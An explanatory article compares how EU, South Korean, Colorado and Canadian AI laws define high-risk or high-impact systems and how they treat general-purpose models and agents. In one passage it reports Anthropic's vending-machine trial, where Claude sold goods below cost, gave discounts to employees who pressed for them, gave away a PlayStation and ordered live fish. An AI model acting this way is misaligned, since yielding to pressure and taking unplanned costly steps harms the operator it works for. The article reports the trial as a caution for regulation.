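# How high-risk AI definitions in the EU, South Korea, Colorado and Canada handle general-purpose and agentic systems

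## High-risk categories, general-purpose models and agents

A general law on artificial intelligence covers both spam filters and programs that score loan applicants, which few people would want to regulate in the same way. The European Union, South Korea and the US state of Colorado therefore created a category of systems subject to heavier duties, and a Canadian government proposed one. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's first statute, from 2024, use the term "high-risk AI system". South Korea's AI Basic Act uses "high-impact AI", and the drafts of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) used "high-impact system". Colorado's second statute, from 2026, instead covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that influences a "consequential decision", meaning a decision with important effects on a person in a named field such as employment or lending.

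A system usually counts as high-risk because of what people use it for. In the EU, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the same ranking method applied to holiday destinations is not.

The EU Act's requirements for high-risk systems are demanding. The company that puts such a system on the market must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and intervene. Before the first sale, it must also complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against these requirements. For most of the listed uses, the company carries out this assessment itself. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs.

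*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the EU AI Act handles agents, observes that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, so few of them apply to a system just outside that category. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the Act bans for everyone, including social scoring. Some systems below the high-risk level, such as chatbots, must also tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Commission says most AI systems pose limited or no risk, so the high-risk duties don't apply to most of them.

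The other laws impose different duties. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists risk management plans, measures to explain the system's outputs, safeguards for users, human oversight and record-keeping as requirements for high-impact AI in South Korea. Colorado's 2024 Act had comparable requirements, including a duty of care and impact assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced it, requires less. A developer has to give its business customers documentation on intended uses, known limitations and training data. The customer has to tell people that it uses the tool in decisions about them. If a decision goes against someone, the customer has thirty days to explain what part the tool played. That person can then ask to have wrong data corrected and, only "to the extent commercially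 reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision.

Some of the differences come from the laws' origins. The EU Act borrows its conformity assessment from product safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a machine or medical device is for and shows that it is safe for that purpose before selling it. Colorado's 2024 Act started from decisions about people, such as refusing someone a job or loan. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Act's aim as preventing algorithmic discrimination.

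### Models, systems and agents

The office assistants that now come with word processors and email programs show the difference between a model, a system and an agent. The model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns one stretch of text into another. It has no screen and no access to anyone's mailbox. The company that sells the assistant turns the model into a system customers can use by giving it an interface, connecting it to documents and mail, and adding instructions and filters. The assistant works as an agent when a customer can give it a goal, such as filling a warehouse vacancy by the end of the month, and leave it to write the advertisement, read the applications and book the interviews.

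The EU Act defines the first two layers. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit. Unlike ordinary software, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) that can affect a physical or virtual environment. This broad definition determines only whether the Act can apply, not how risky a system is.

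The same Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A general-purpose AI system, such as the office assistant or a chatbot, builds on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes.

The EU AI Act treats models and systems differently, and only a system can be high-risk. Article 2 names the two separately when it sets out whom the Act binds, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the 2026 changes to the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, says the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model such as Google's Gemini therefore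 falls under the model rules however it is used, while a product built on Gemini may be high-risk, depending on its use.

The Act does not define agents. Gardhouse and colleagues use the term for systems that independently take actions towards complex goals, using outside tools and with only limited or intermittent human oversight. On their reading, most agents are AI systems under Article 3(1) but are not necessarily high-risk. Like any other system, an agent becomes high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates or if its provider intends it for a use that the Act lists. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, includes "Agentic AI" in a new annex of codes that independent testing bodies use to declare which kinds of AI they are competent to assess. The term appears under a heading for emerging technologies that no other code covers, and its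 inclusion does not affect whether an agent is high-risk.

The EU Act assigns duties to providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. In the office assistant example, the software company is the provider of the system and the firm with the warehouse is the deployer. A third company may be the provider of the model.

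Colorado calls the EU's "provider" a "developer" and defines "deployer" more narrowly. Under Senate Bill 26-189, a business is a deployer only if it deploys a "covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology), one that it uses to materially influence a consequential decision. A firm that uses the assistant only to draft letters is a deployer under EU law but neither a developer nor a deployer under Colorado's. South Korea's Act places its duties on "AI business operators", who either develop AI or offer products or services that use it.

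### The four regimes in December 2026

| Place | Law | Category | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | High-risk AI system | In force, but the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | In effect since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year on most fines and investigations |
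| Colorado | Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) | High-risk AI system | The legislature repealed it before it applied |
| Colorado | Senate Bill 26-189 (2026) | Covered ADMT | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Canada | AIDA, part of Bill C-27 | High-impact system | Never became law; the bill died on 6 January 2025 |

Annex III of the EU Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment and education. Annex I lists existing product safety laws, and it covers a system that is a product regulated by those laws or a safety component of one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, postponed the duties for both groups because the technical standards were late. Most of those duties had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025 and its chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, so the EU currently applies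 rules to these models but not yet to high-risk uses.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. It is uncertain how far this exempts software that changes every few weeks, because that depends on what counts as a significant change.

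Of the four categories, only South Korea's high-impact category carries duties that are binding today, and the Ministry of Science and ICT is mostly not enforcing them yet. The International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry will generally postpone fact-finding investigations and administrative fines, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations.

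Colorado's 2024 Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order may delay its enforcement. The AI company xAI had sued to block the 2024 Act, and the federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce it, or any law that replaced it in the same session, for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine, writing in May, expected the new statute to take effect on time unless the court granted that request. Only the attorney general can enforce the new statute, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

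Canada has no such law. AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced on 16 June 2022, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. A House of Commons committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session. Every pending bill dies, and the government has to reintroduce it and start from first reading, according to Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025).

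The government has not done that with AIDA. In June 2026 it introduced two narrower bills. Bill C-34 would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots, according to *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). Bill C-36 deals with privacy. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private sector privacy law*, it has no equivalent of AIDA, but it would still make organisations explain certain automated predictions, recommendations and decisions to the people affected. No regulator or court ever applied AIDA's definition of a high-impact system, so that bill's drafts show how a government meant to define such systems but not how the definition would have worked in practice.

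### Sorting before release

Companies need to determine early how these laws classify their systems. A provider in the EU has to know whether its system is high-risk before the first sale, because the conformity assessment must come first. For South Korea, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess their products before launch. Coverage under Colorado's new statute depends on how a tool is actually used, but the developer's disclosure duties are tied to the uses for which the tool was marketed, configured, sold or licensed.

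If a program does only one thing, such as scoring credit, its provider can usually judge before release whether it is high-risk. A general-purpose office assistant is harder to classify. Its provider may honestly describe it as a tool for drafting and summarising, and release it outside the high-risk category. Six months later, a manager may paste in sixty job applications and ask for the best five. The assistant is then doing the work of recruitment software, even though the software itself has not changed.

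An agent adds a further difficulty, because the manager may never ask for a ranking. The manager tells the agent to fill the vacancy, and the agent ranks the applicants as one of the steps it chooses. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU Act tacitly assumes that a system's boundaries can be drawn at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the people responsible have clearly separate roles. They think these assumptions are workable for conventional AI but brittle for agents.

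They use a vending machine as an example. Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude run one in its offices and told it to stock the machine, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what the staff liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who pressed for them, and offered to deliver goods in person. Anthropic later repeated the trial with better models and oversight tools, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, and running a vending machine is not a high-risk use under any of these laws. But an agent asked to hire a warehouse worker could also take steps nobody had planned, and one of them might be a use that these laws list as high-risk.

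## Which uses each law lists

A use must be on a law's list before the provider's intent or the system's influence on a decision matters. All four regimes include hiring and access to credit in some form. The lists otherwise differ considerably, partly because the EU and South Korea also set out to regulate vehicles and public utilities, while Colorado and Canada concentrated on how organisations treat people.

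### Two routes in the EU

In the EU, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use. The product route has two conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online edition of that provision of the AI Act. The system must be a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

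The European Union's *Annex I* lists twenty laws in two sections, not individual products. The eleven laws in Section A cover toys, lifts, pleasure boats, gas appliances, medical devices and similar goods. The nine in Section B mostly cover transport, including cars, tractors, trains and aviation. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and it applies only a few of the Act's articles to Section B products. An AI component in a factory robot can still be high-risk, but the Act's own requirements apply to the robot only if the EU writes them into machinery law.

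A component is a "safety component" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose, so the term covers more than devices such as alarms and emergency brakes.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation, illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. Software that makes an appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. Software that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would mean a cold house or a large bill. The draft does not count purely financial loss or damage to reputation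 as relevant dangers.

Stand-alone systems become high-risk through the European Union's *Annex III*, which has eight areas:

- Biometrics: identifying people at a distance, categorising them by sensitive attributes, and recognising emotions.
- Critical infrastructure: safety components for road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- Education: deciding on admission, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.
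- Employment: recruiting and evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring workers.
- Essential services: deciding who gets public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls and patients.
- Law enforcement: assessing who may commit a crime or become a victim of one, detecting lies, evaluating evidence, and profiling people during investigations.
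- Migration: detecting lies, assessing the risks that travellers pose, examining asylum and visa applications, and identifying people.
- Justice and democracy: helping judges to research and apply the law, and influencing how people vote.

Annex III divides these eight areas into 25 entries. A system in one of the areas is high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the entries. In the Annex III chapter of its draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the list exhaustive and says that this spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens.

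The entries are often narrower than the names of the areas suggest. An insurer's pricing software is high-risk for life and health policies but not for car insurance. A program that helps a judge interpret the law is high-risk, but the same program in a law firm is not, unless the firm is acting on the court's behalf. Credit scoring is high-risk only when the system evaluates an individual rather than a company. The Commission reads this entry as excluding even a business owner who personally backs a company loan, because the credit goes mainly to the company.

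Annex III excludes biometric checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, systems that detect financial fraud, and tools that organise the logistics of a political campaign. Article 6(3) also lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if its task is minor and it does not profile people.

### South Korea's areas

South Korea's Act defines high-impact AI as AI that is used in a listed area and could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. Article 2(4) lists ten areas and allows the government to add others by presidential decree. These details come from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

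Five of the ten areas mainly concern physical safety: energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices and transport. Health care provision involves both safety and access to treatment. The other four mainly concern people's rights: the use of biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests, decisions by public bodies that affect the public, student assessment up to the end of secondary school, and judgments or evaluations that significantly affect someone's rights and obligations. The statute gives hiring and loan assessments as examples of the last area, which could therefore also cover a decision on a tenancy or an insurance policy.

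A company applies the definition in two steps, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's commentary on the science ministry's draft guideline, *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). It first checks whether the system operates in a listed area. If so, it considers which rights or interests are at stake and how far the system increases the risk to them. It should also consider the system's benefits and how acceptable society finds it. A program that tidies up meter readings for an electricity company would pass the first step but probably not the second.

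The ministry's final guideline, from January 2026, covers far less than the statute's wording suggests. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), a law review article on how the ministry implemented the Act, reports that the guideline covers only fully automated uses in hiring and in the supply of electricity and drinking water. The guideline also covers health services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene, but only certain types of loan review on which AI has a significant effect.

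The ministry said that few current systems qualify as high-impact AI, other than cars that can drive themselves without a person ready to take over. But a government decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the duties for high-impact AI if they comply with the laws for their own sector. The statute's ten areas are therefore a poor guide to how many companies have such duties today.

### Colorado's decision fields

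Colorado's lists contain only decisions about people. The 2024 Act listed eight fields: education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A decision in one of these fields was consequential if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer received the service or opportunity, or on its cost or terms. Refusing a mortgage would count, as would charging one borrower a much higher rate than another.

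The 2026 statute keeps most of these fields, including employment, housing and lending. It appears to drop legal services and to limit housing to buying or renting a home. These changes are small compared with the cuts to companies' duties, and neither would affect a business that uses AI to screen job applicants.

Housing is the clearest case in which Colorado's list is wider than the EU's. Annex III does not list software that landlords use to choose tenants, so it would be high-risk in the EU only if its provider intended it for a use that is listed, such as scoring applicants' credit. Colorado's list omits the power grid and policing, which Annex III includes.

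### Canada's seven classes

Canada's AIDA listed no uses when the government introduced it in 2022. It defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria in regulations, which nobody had written yet. The bill set out duties for high-impact systems, but a company could not tell from it whether its own system was high-impact.

On 28 November 2023, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a House of Commons committee a set of amendments that filled the gap. In the accompanying guide, his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), said that both companies and members of Parliament had asked for more clarity. A system would now be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall into one of seven classes:

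1. Employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion, training and dismissal.
2. Decisions on whether to provide services to a person, which services, at what cost and in what order of priority.
3. Biometric data, when a system uses it to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind.
4. Moderating content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, and deciding how prominently to show it.
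5. Health care and emergency services, except for uses that already make a product a medical device.
6. Decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people in their proceedings.
7. Helping police and other peace officers to carry out their law enforcement duties.

The second class is broad. The EU's corresponding area covers only certain "essential" services, and Colorado required a significant effect on the consumer. The Canadian text had neither limit, so a program that decided which streaming customers got a discount could have been high-impact. ISED expected the duties to vary with the risk, and a low-risk use within a class would have needed very little mitigation. This would have reduced the burden on companies, but they would still have had to work out how much mitigation each use needed.

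### The lists side by side

The table uses Colorado's 2024 list and the statutory text of South Korea's Act, without the ministry's later narrowing.

| Field | EU | South Korea | Colorado (2024) | Canada (2023 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation, monitoring | Hiring and similar judgments | Employment and job opportunities | Recruitment, pay, promotion, training, dismissal |
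| Credit and insurance | Credit scores; life and health insurance | Loan assessments; insurance not named | Both | As services to individuals |
| Housing | Not listed | Not named | Listed | As a service to individuals |
| Education | Admission, evaluation, level of education, cheating in tests | Student assessment up to secondary school | Enrolment and opportunities | Not named, but may count as a service |
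| Health | Access to public health care, emergency triage; medical devices through Annex I | Health care provision and medical devices | Health care services | Health care and emergency services, without medical devices |
| Public benefits | Eligibility, payment and recovery | Public decisions that affect people | Essential government services | Partly, as services to individuals |
| Police, courts and borders | All three | Biometrics in investigations; public decisions | Not listed | Police, courts and administrative bodies |
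| Biometrics outside policing | Remote identification, sensitive categories, emotions | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Identification, behaviour and state of mind |
| Utilities and transport | Safety components; vehicles through Annex I | Energy, water, nuclear facilities, transport | Not listed | Not listed |
| Elections | Influencing votes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
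| Ranking and moderating content | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

The laws differ most in the row for utilities and transport. If a program that balances an electricity grid fails, a city may lose power, but the program has not made a decision about anyone in particular. Colorado's definition does not cover such a program, because a consequential decision has to affect what a consumer gets or pays. Canada's draft would not have covered it either, unless it also did something on the list, such as deciding whose supply to restore first. In the EU and South Korea, the danger to life and safety is enough by itself for the program to be covered.

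Even so, the EU and South Korea define this field differently. In the electricity supply, Annex III covers AI systems used as safety components, while Article 2(4) of the Korean Act covers energy supply as a whole and relies on the general condition to exclude harmless systems. An AI agent that reorganises a power company's maintenance schedule could therefore come under the Korean statute if a mistake might cause a serious accident, even if nobody sold it as a safety device. The agent might also meet the EU's consequences test, but its provider would have to establish that it was a component in the operation of the grid and not merely an office tool.

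The laws also differ over public and private users. In the EU, the entries on policing, migration and public benefits apply when a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses the system. The European Commission says the phrase "on behalf of" is meant to stop authorities from avoiding the rules by outsourcing. The policing entries do not cover a department store that scores its own customers for theft risk, but the biometric entries may if the store uses facial recognition.

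Canada's AIDA would have dealt with the public sector less directly. It did not regulate government institutions, which ISED said already had to follow the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and a federal directive on automated decisions. It would have imposed duties on companies that sold high-impact systems to police forces, courts and health authorities across provincial or national borders. The Act would not have covered a program that a police force built for itself, but the supplier of an equivalent program would have had to assess it for bias.

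Only Canada listed the ranking and moderation of online content. ISED conceded that bias in these systems might not immediately affect anyone's health or livelihood, but argued that they influence what a whole society reads. It gave the example of moderation software that cannot distinguish between people who describe violence they have suffered and people who promote violence. It was also concerned that recommendation algorithms can create feedback loops that harm vulnerable users, especially children.

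The EU covers online platforms in a separate law, the Digital Services Act, so ranking can be regulated even though Annex III does not list it. The AI Act's election entry could apply to a ranking system only if the provider intended it to influence votes. A company that ranks posts by how long people look at them does not have that intention, even if the ranking affects an election.

### Four things the lists barely cover

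A general-purpose assistant can now write and run programs, operate a browser, answer medical questions and look for weaknesses in a computer network. None of the lists has an entry for programming. If an agent writes software that ranks job applicants, all four regimes list the software's use, but not the act of writing it. Deleting a company's customer database by mistake is not a listed use either, however much the company loses.

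South Korea's law comes closest to covering a coding agent, because it defines its areas by where people use a system. An agent with permission to change the live software of a waterworks might meet both parts of the statutory definition. Under the ministry's guideline, however, it would probably count as high-impact only if it ran the water supply without human involvement.

Agents that operate a browser or bank account don't fit the lists well either. Every list mentions finance, but the entries cover organisations that judge a person, such as a bank that refuses a loan, rather than software that acts for the person. An agent that pays a fraudulent invoice from its user's account has not scored anyone's credit or denied anyone a financial service. South Korea's wording about a person's "rights and obligations" could be stretched to cover an agent that signs a contract for its user, but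 the statute refers to judgments and evaluations, and both its examples involve assessing someone. The EU's product route is unlikely to apply, since a purely financial loss does not make software a safety component.

The lists differ most on health advice. ISED gave systems that offer health advice directly to Canadians over the internet as an example of its fifth class, which it also intended to cover mental health. In the EU, Annex III covers access to public health care and the triage of emergency patients, but not health advice. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment may be a medical device and so become high-risk through Annex I, but a general chatbot that answers a question about chest pain usually has no such declared purpose. Colorado's health care field covers whether a patient receives care and on what terms, so bad advice from a chatbot would not normally be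 a consequential decision.

Emotional support is even harder to classify. The EU AI Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics and defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. This definition may cover a companion app that analyses a user's voice, but it does not cover one that only responds to typed messages.

The product route can be equally odd, because it could make a companion chatbot high-risk in a child's toy but not on the child's phone. The European Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health, so a chatbot built into the toy could be a safety component. It would then be high-risk if toy safety law required an independent assessment of the toy.

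Breaking into computer systems is not a listed use in any of the four places. The EU's entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components of digital networks, but not programs that attack those networks. Under the AI Act's recitals, components of critical infrastructure used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, although the European Commission notes that this exclusion does not apply to products under Annex I. A security program in a medical device could therefore be a safety component if its failure put patients in danger.

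### Deliberate omissions and surprises

Some of these omissions were deliberate. Canada excluded medical devices because its health ministry already assessed them before sale and monitored them afterwards. Colorado's 2024 Act listed many ordinary technologies, from spell-checkers to cybersecurity software, that were not high-risk unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision. The list included chatbots that gave people information or recommendations, as long as their terms of use prohibited discriminatory and harmful content.

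Canada's drafters also addressed open-ended use, but outside the seven classes. ISED observed that users of general-purpose systems were "not only expected, but encouraged" to find unanticipated uses for them, and it proposed separate duties for those systems, including continued monitoring after release. The EU's Act likewise has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and it is under those rules that a model's ability to attack computer networks matters. The absence of computer intrusion from a list of uses is therefore weak evidence that legislators overlooked it, and few providers would declare intrusion as their product's purpose in any case.

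"Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images, are better evidence of surprise. Annex III has no entry for them. In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the European Union attributed the need for new rules partly to the spread of such systems since it adopted the Act. It banned them instead of adding a 26th entry to Annex III, and it also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

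The bans cover what a system can do as well as its declared use. A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system for making such images, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes and lacks adequate safeguards. A general image generator can therefore violate the ban even if its provider never intended or advertised that use. If the EU had instead added nudification to Annex III in the usual form, as a use that the provider intends, it would have missed those generators.

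It is less clear whether the drafters overlooked agents that operate browsers and bank accounts. They settled the text of Annex III in 2024, when such agents were still rudimentary. By July 2026, companies were selling these agents widely, and the EU had amended the Act without changing any of the 25 entries. Legislators almost certainly knew about the agents by then, but the amendments were mainly meant to postpone and simplify existing rules, so the unchanged list does not prove that legislators considered adding agents and decided against it.

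## How a system's purpose is determined

Nearly every entry in Annex III covers AI systems "intended to be used" for something, though the entries on remote biometric identification and emergency calls are worded slightly differently. A program that only ranks job applicants plainly has a listed use. An office assistant can also rank applicants, among many other tasks, so someone has to decide whether ranking is part of its purpose. In the EU, the answer depends on what the provider has written or said about the product. Canada's draft had a similar test, while Colorado and South Korea give more weight to how people use a system.

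### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. This is determined from the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation, so an authority does not need to find out what the company's managers privately had in mind. If the provider advertises the system in a brochure as a way to shortlist candidates, shortlisting is an intended use. A sales representative's promise that the system can do this would probably count as a "statement".

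In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission equates "intended to be used" with the purpose that the provider has defined. The provider has to check that purpose, not the customer's plans, against Annex III before putting the system on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The purpose counts whether or not the system achieves it. For example, a chatbot built to win votes for a candidate has a listed use even if it never changes a voter's mind, regardless of whether a party or an outside advocacy group runs it.

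A system is covered by the list if even one of its uses is listed, however many harmless uses it also has. For example, a credit-scoring program offered mainly for scoring companies is covered if it is also offered for scoring individuals. The Commission says human involvement, such as having a person make the final decision, does not change what a system is for, although it may help a provider show that the system's task is minor enough for the Article 6(3) filter.

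Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Suppose a company sells a program only for drafting letters, and a manager uses it to rank job applications. Even though the company could easily have predicted this, the ranking does not make the program high-risk, because misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

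Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to consider foreseeable misuse when assessing the system's risks. For instance, a company that sells software for shortlisting new accountants should think about employers who might use the same scores to choose whom to dismiss. The company with the letter-drafting program has no such duty because its product is not high-risk.

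A provider therefore has considerable control over how the law classifies its product. This is normal in product safety law. A wrist sensor, for example, may be a medical device if its maker sells it for diagnosing heart conditions, but not if the maker sells it for tracking exercise. The approach works well enough when a product has one valuable function, because a company that never mentions that function will struggle to sell the product. But a company can sell an AI office assistant without mentioning hiring, and some buyers will still use it to hire people.

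### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft covers systems with several purposes and general-purpose AI systems. An authority would first read the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation together. If these present the system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses and the system is therefore high-risk. Under the draft, this applies "in particular" where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

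Under paragraph 12, a provider also cannot rely on a sentence in its terms of service that forbids high-risk uses if its examples or general presentation promote them. Any limits have to be clear and concrete, and the provider has to describe them consistently in all its materials.

Under paragraph 12, a provider that offers its system for everything therefore has to state which uses it excludes. Failing to mention a use counts against the provider, whereas on a narrow reading of Article 3(12) it could argue that it never intended that use. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe a system's functions unambiguously from the start and, if they intend it for a variety of contexts, describe those contexts too. Providers still make the assessment themselves, but market surveillance authorities supervise it.

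The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), describes the result as effectively a presumption that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has taken clear and coherent steps to exclude them. The firm gives Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the legal assistant Harvey as examples of multi-purpose systems whose status companies regularly ask about. It notes that many providers of such systems mention recruitment, legal research or decisions by public bodies in their marketing, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough.

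In the same analysis, DLA Piper also says that the user defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose system by choosing what to do with it. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), under which only the provider's intention counts. A customer that puts a product to a listed use may take on the provider's duties under a different article, but this does not determine how the product should have been classified before it was sold.

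The chapter on elections shows more clearly what a successful exclusion might involve. According to *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a briefing by the European Partnership for Democracy, the draft leaves out general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards" against influencing elections. Examples include a chatbot that tells users it cannot give voting advice and one that gives only neutral information, such as how to register, where to vote and where to find the parties' official websites.

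Unlike paragraph 12, which concerns what the provider writes, these safeguards concern the chatbot's behavior. A provider might forbid voting advice in all its documents and still sell a chatbot that recommends a party to anyone who asks. Paragraph 12 alone would suggest that this chatbot is not high-risk, but the examples in the election chapter suggest that the provider also needs to change how the chatbot responds. EPD reads the chapter to mean that a general chatbot without such a safeguard can count as a voter advice application, a tool that matches people to the party closest to their views. The draft treats these applications as high-risk.

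The guidelines will not bind anyone, even in their final form. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities are likely to start from the Commission's view, and a company that disagrees might have to argue its case in court.

### Whether the paragraphs are consistent

Paragraph 12 implies that a provider can intend a use it never mentioned, which seems hard to reconcile with other parts of the draft. Paragraph 10 excludes foreseeable misuse from a system's purpose. Paragraph 77 bases classification on the purpose the provider has defined, and paragraph 78 requires the provider to assess that purpose before release.

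Most of the conflict disappears if paragraph 12 is a rule for interpreting the provider's own words. On that reading, a company that sells an assistant for any office task has offered it for sorting job applications, even if it never mentions them. The provider still sets the purpose before release. A manager who uses the assistant to rank applicants is using it as advertised, so this is not misuse.

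The sentence about "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" uses is more troublesome, because Article 3(13) uses foreseeability as the test for uses outside the intended purpose. If a use became intended just because the provider could foresee it, the article's definition of misuse would cover very little. The letter-drafting program would become high-risk as soon as its provider could expect managers to rank applicants with it.

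The draft avoids this only if the provider must first have presented the system as suitable for almost anything, and foreseeability then helps to identify which listed uses that claim includes. An assistant that works only with text can compare job applications but cannot identify faces in a crowd, so its provider would not have to exclude facial recognition. This is the most sensible reading, but the words "in particular" don't quite support it, because they introduce an example rather than a limit. Under a literal reading, a broad enough claim could include listed uses that the product cannot perform. The Commission could fix this by writing "only where" instead.

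Article 3(12) leaves room for dispute because it refers to the "specific context and conditions of use", and the phrase "any office task" specifies neither. A provider could argue that it had no listed use in mind and that the Commission is inventing one for it. It could add that legislators expressly made foreseeable results count in the 2026 ban on nudification apps, and would have done the same here if they had wanted to.

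The Commission's best answer is that providers could otherwise avoid the law by describing their systems vaguely. A company that accurately described a hiring tool would have to complete a conformity assessment, while a company that sold the same functions in an assistant "for everything" would not. A definition that relies on the provider's own materials can hardly work if providers benefit from saying less. Paragraph 12 is therefore a defensible reading of Article 3(12), though not the only possible one. The argument is strongest when the provider also advertises a listed use.

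The election chapter is harder to reconcile. According to the passage EPD quotes, it covers only systems "specifically intended" to affect voters' choices or turnout, not those "incidentally capable" of doing so. The draft therefore excludes general recommender systems, which choose what people see online, even though it says they can influence political opinions. Yet it appears to include a general chatbot that lacks safeguards.

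A plausible reason to treat the two differently is that a chatbot that answers "Whom should I vote for?" does what a voter advice application does, while a feed that contains some political posts does not. But that reason depends on what the systems do rather than what their providers specifically intend. If "specifically intended" has its ordinary meaning, a general chatbot would usually fall outside the election entry, even if its provider sold it for every purpose. Paragraph 12 suggests the opposite, and the final guidelines need to state which rule prevails.

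### The consultation

The Commission extended the deadline for comments on its draft guidelines from 23 June to 23 July 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups feared the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

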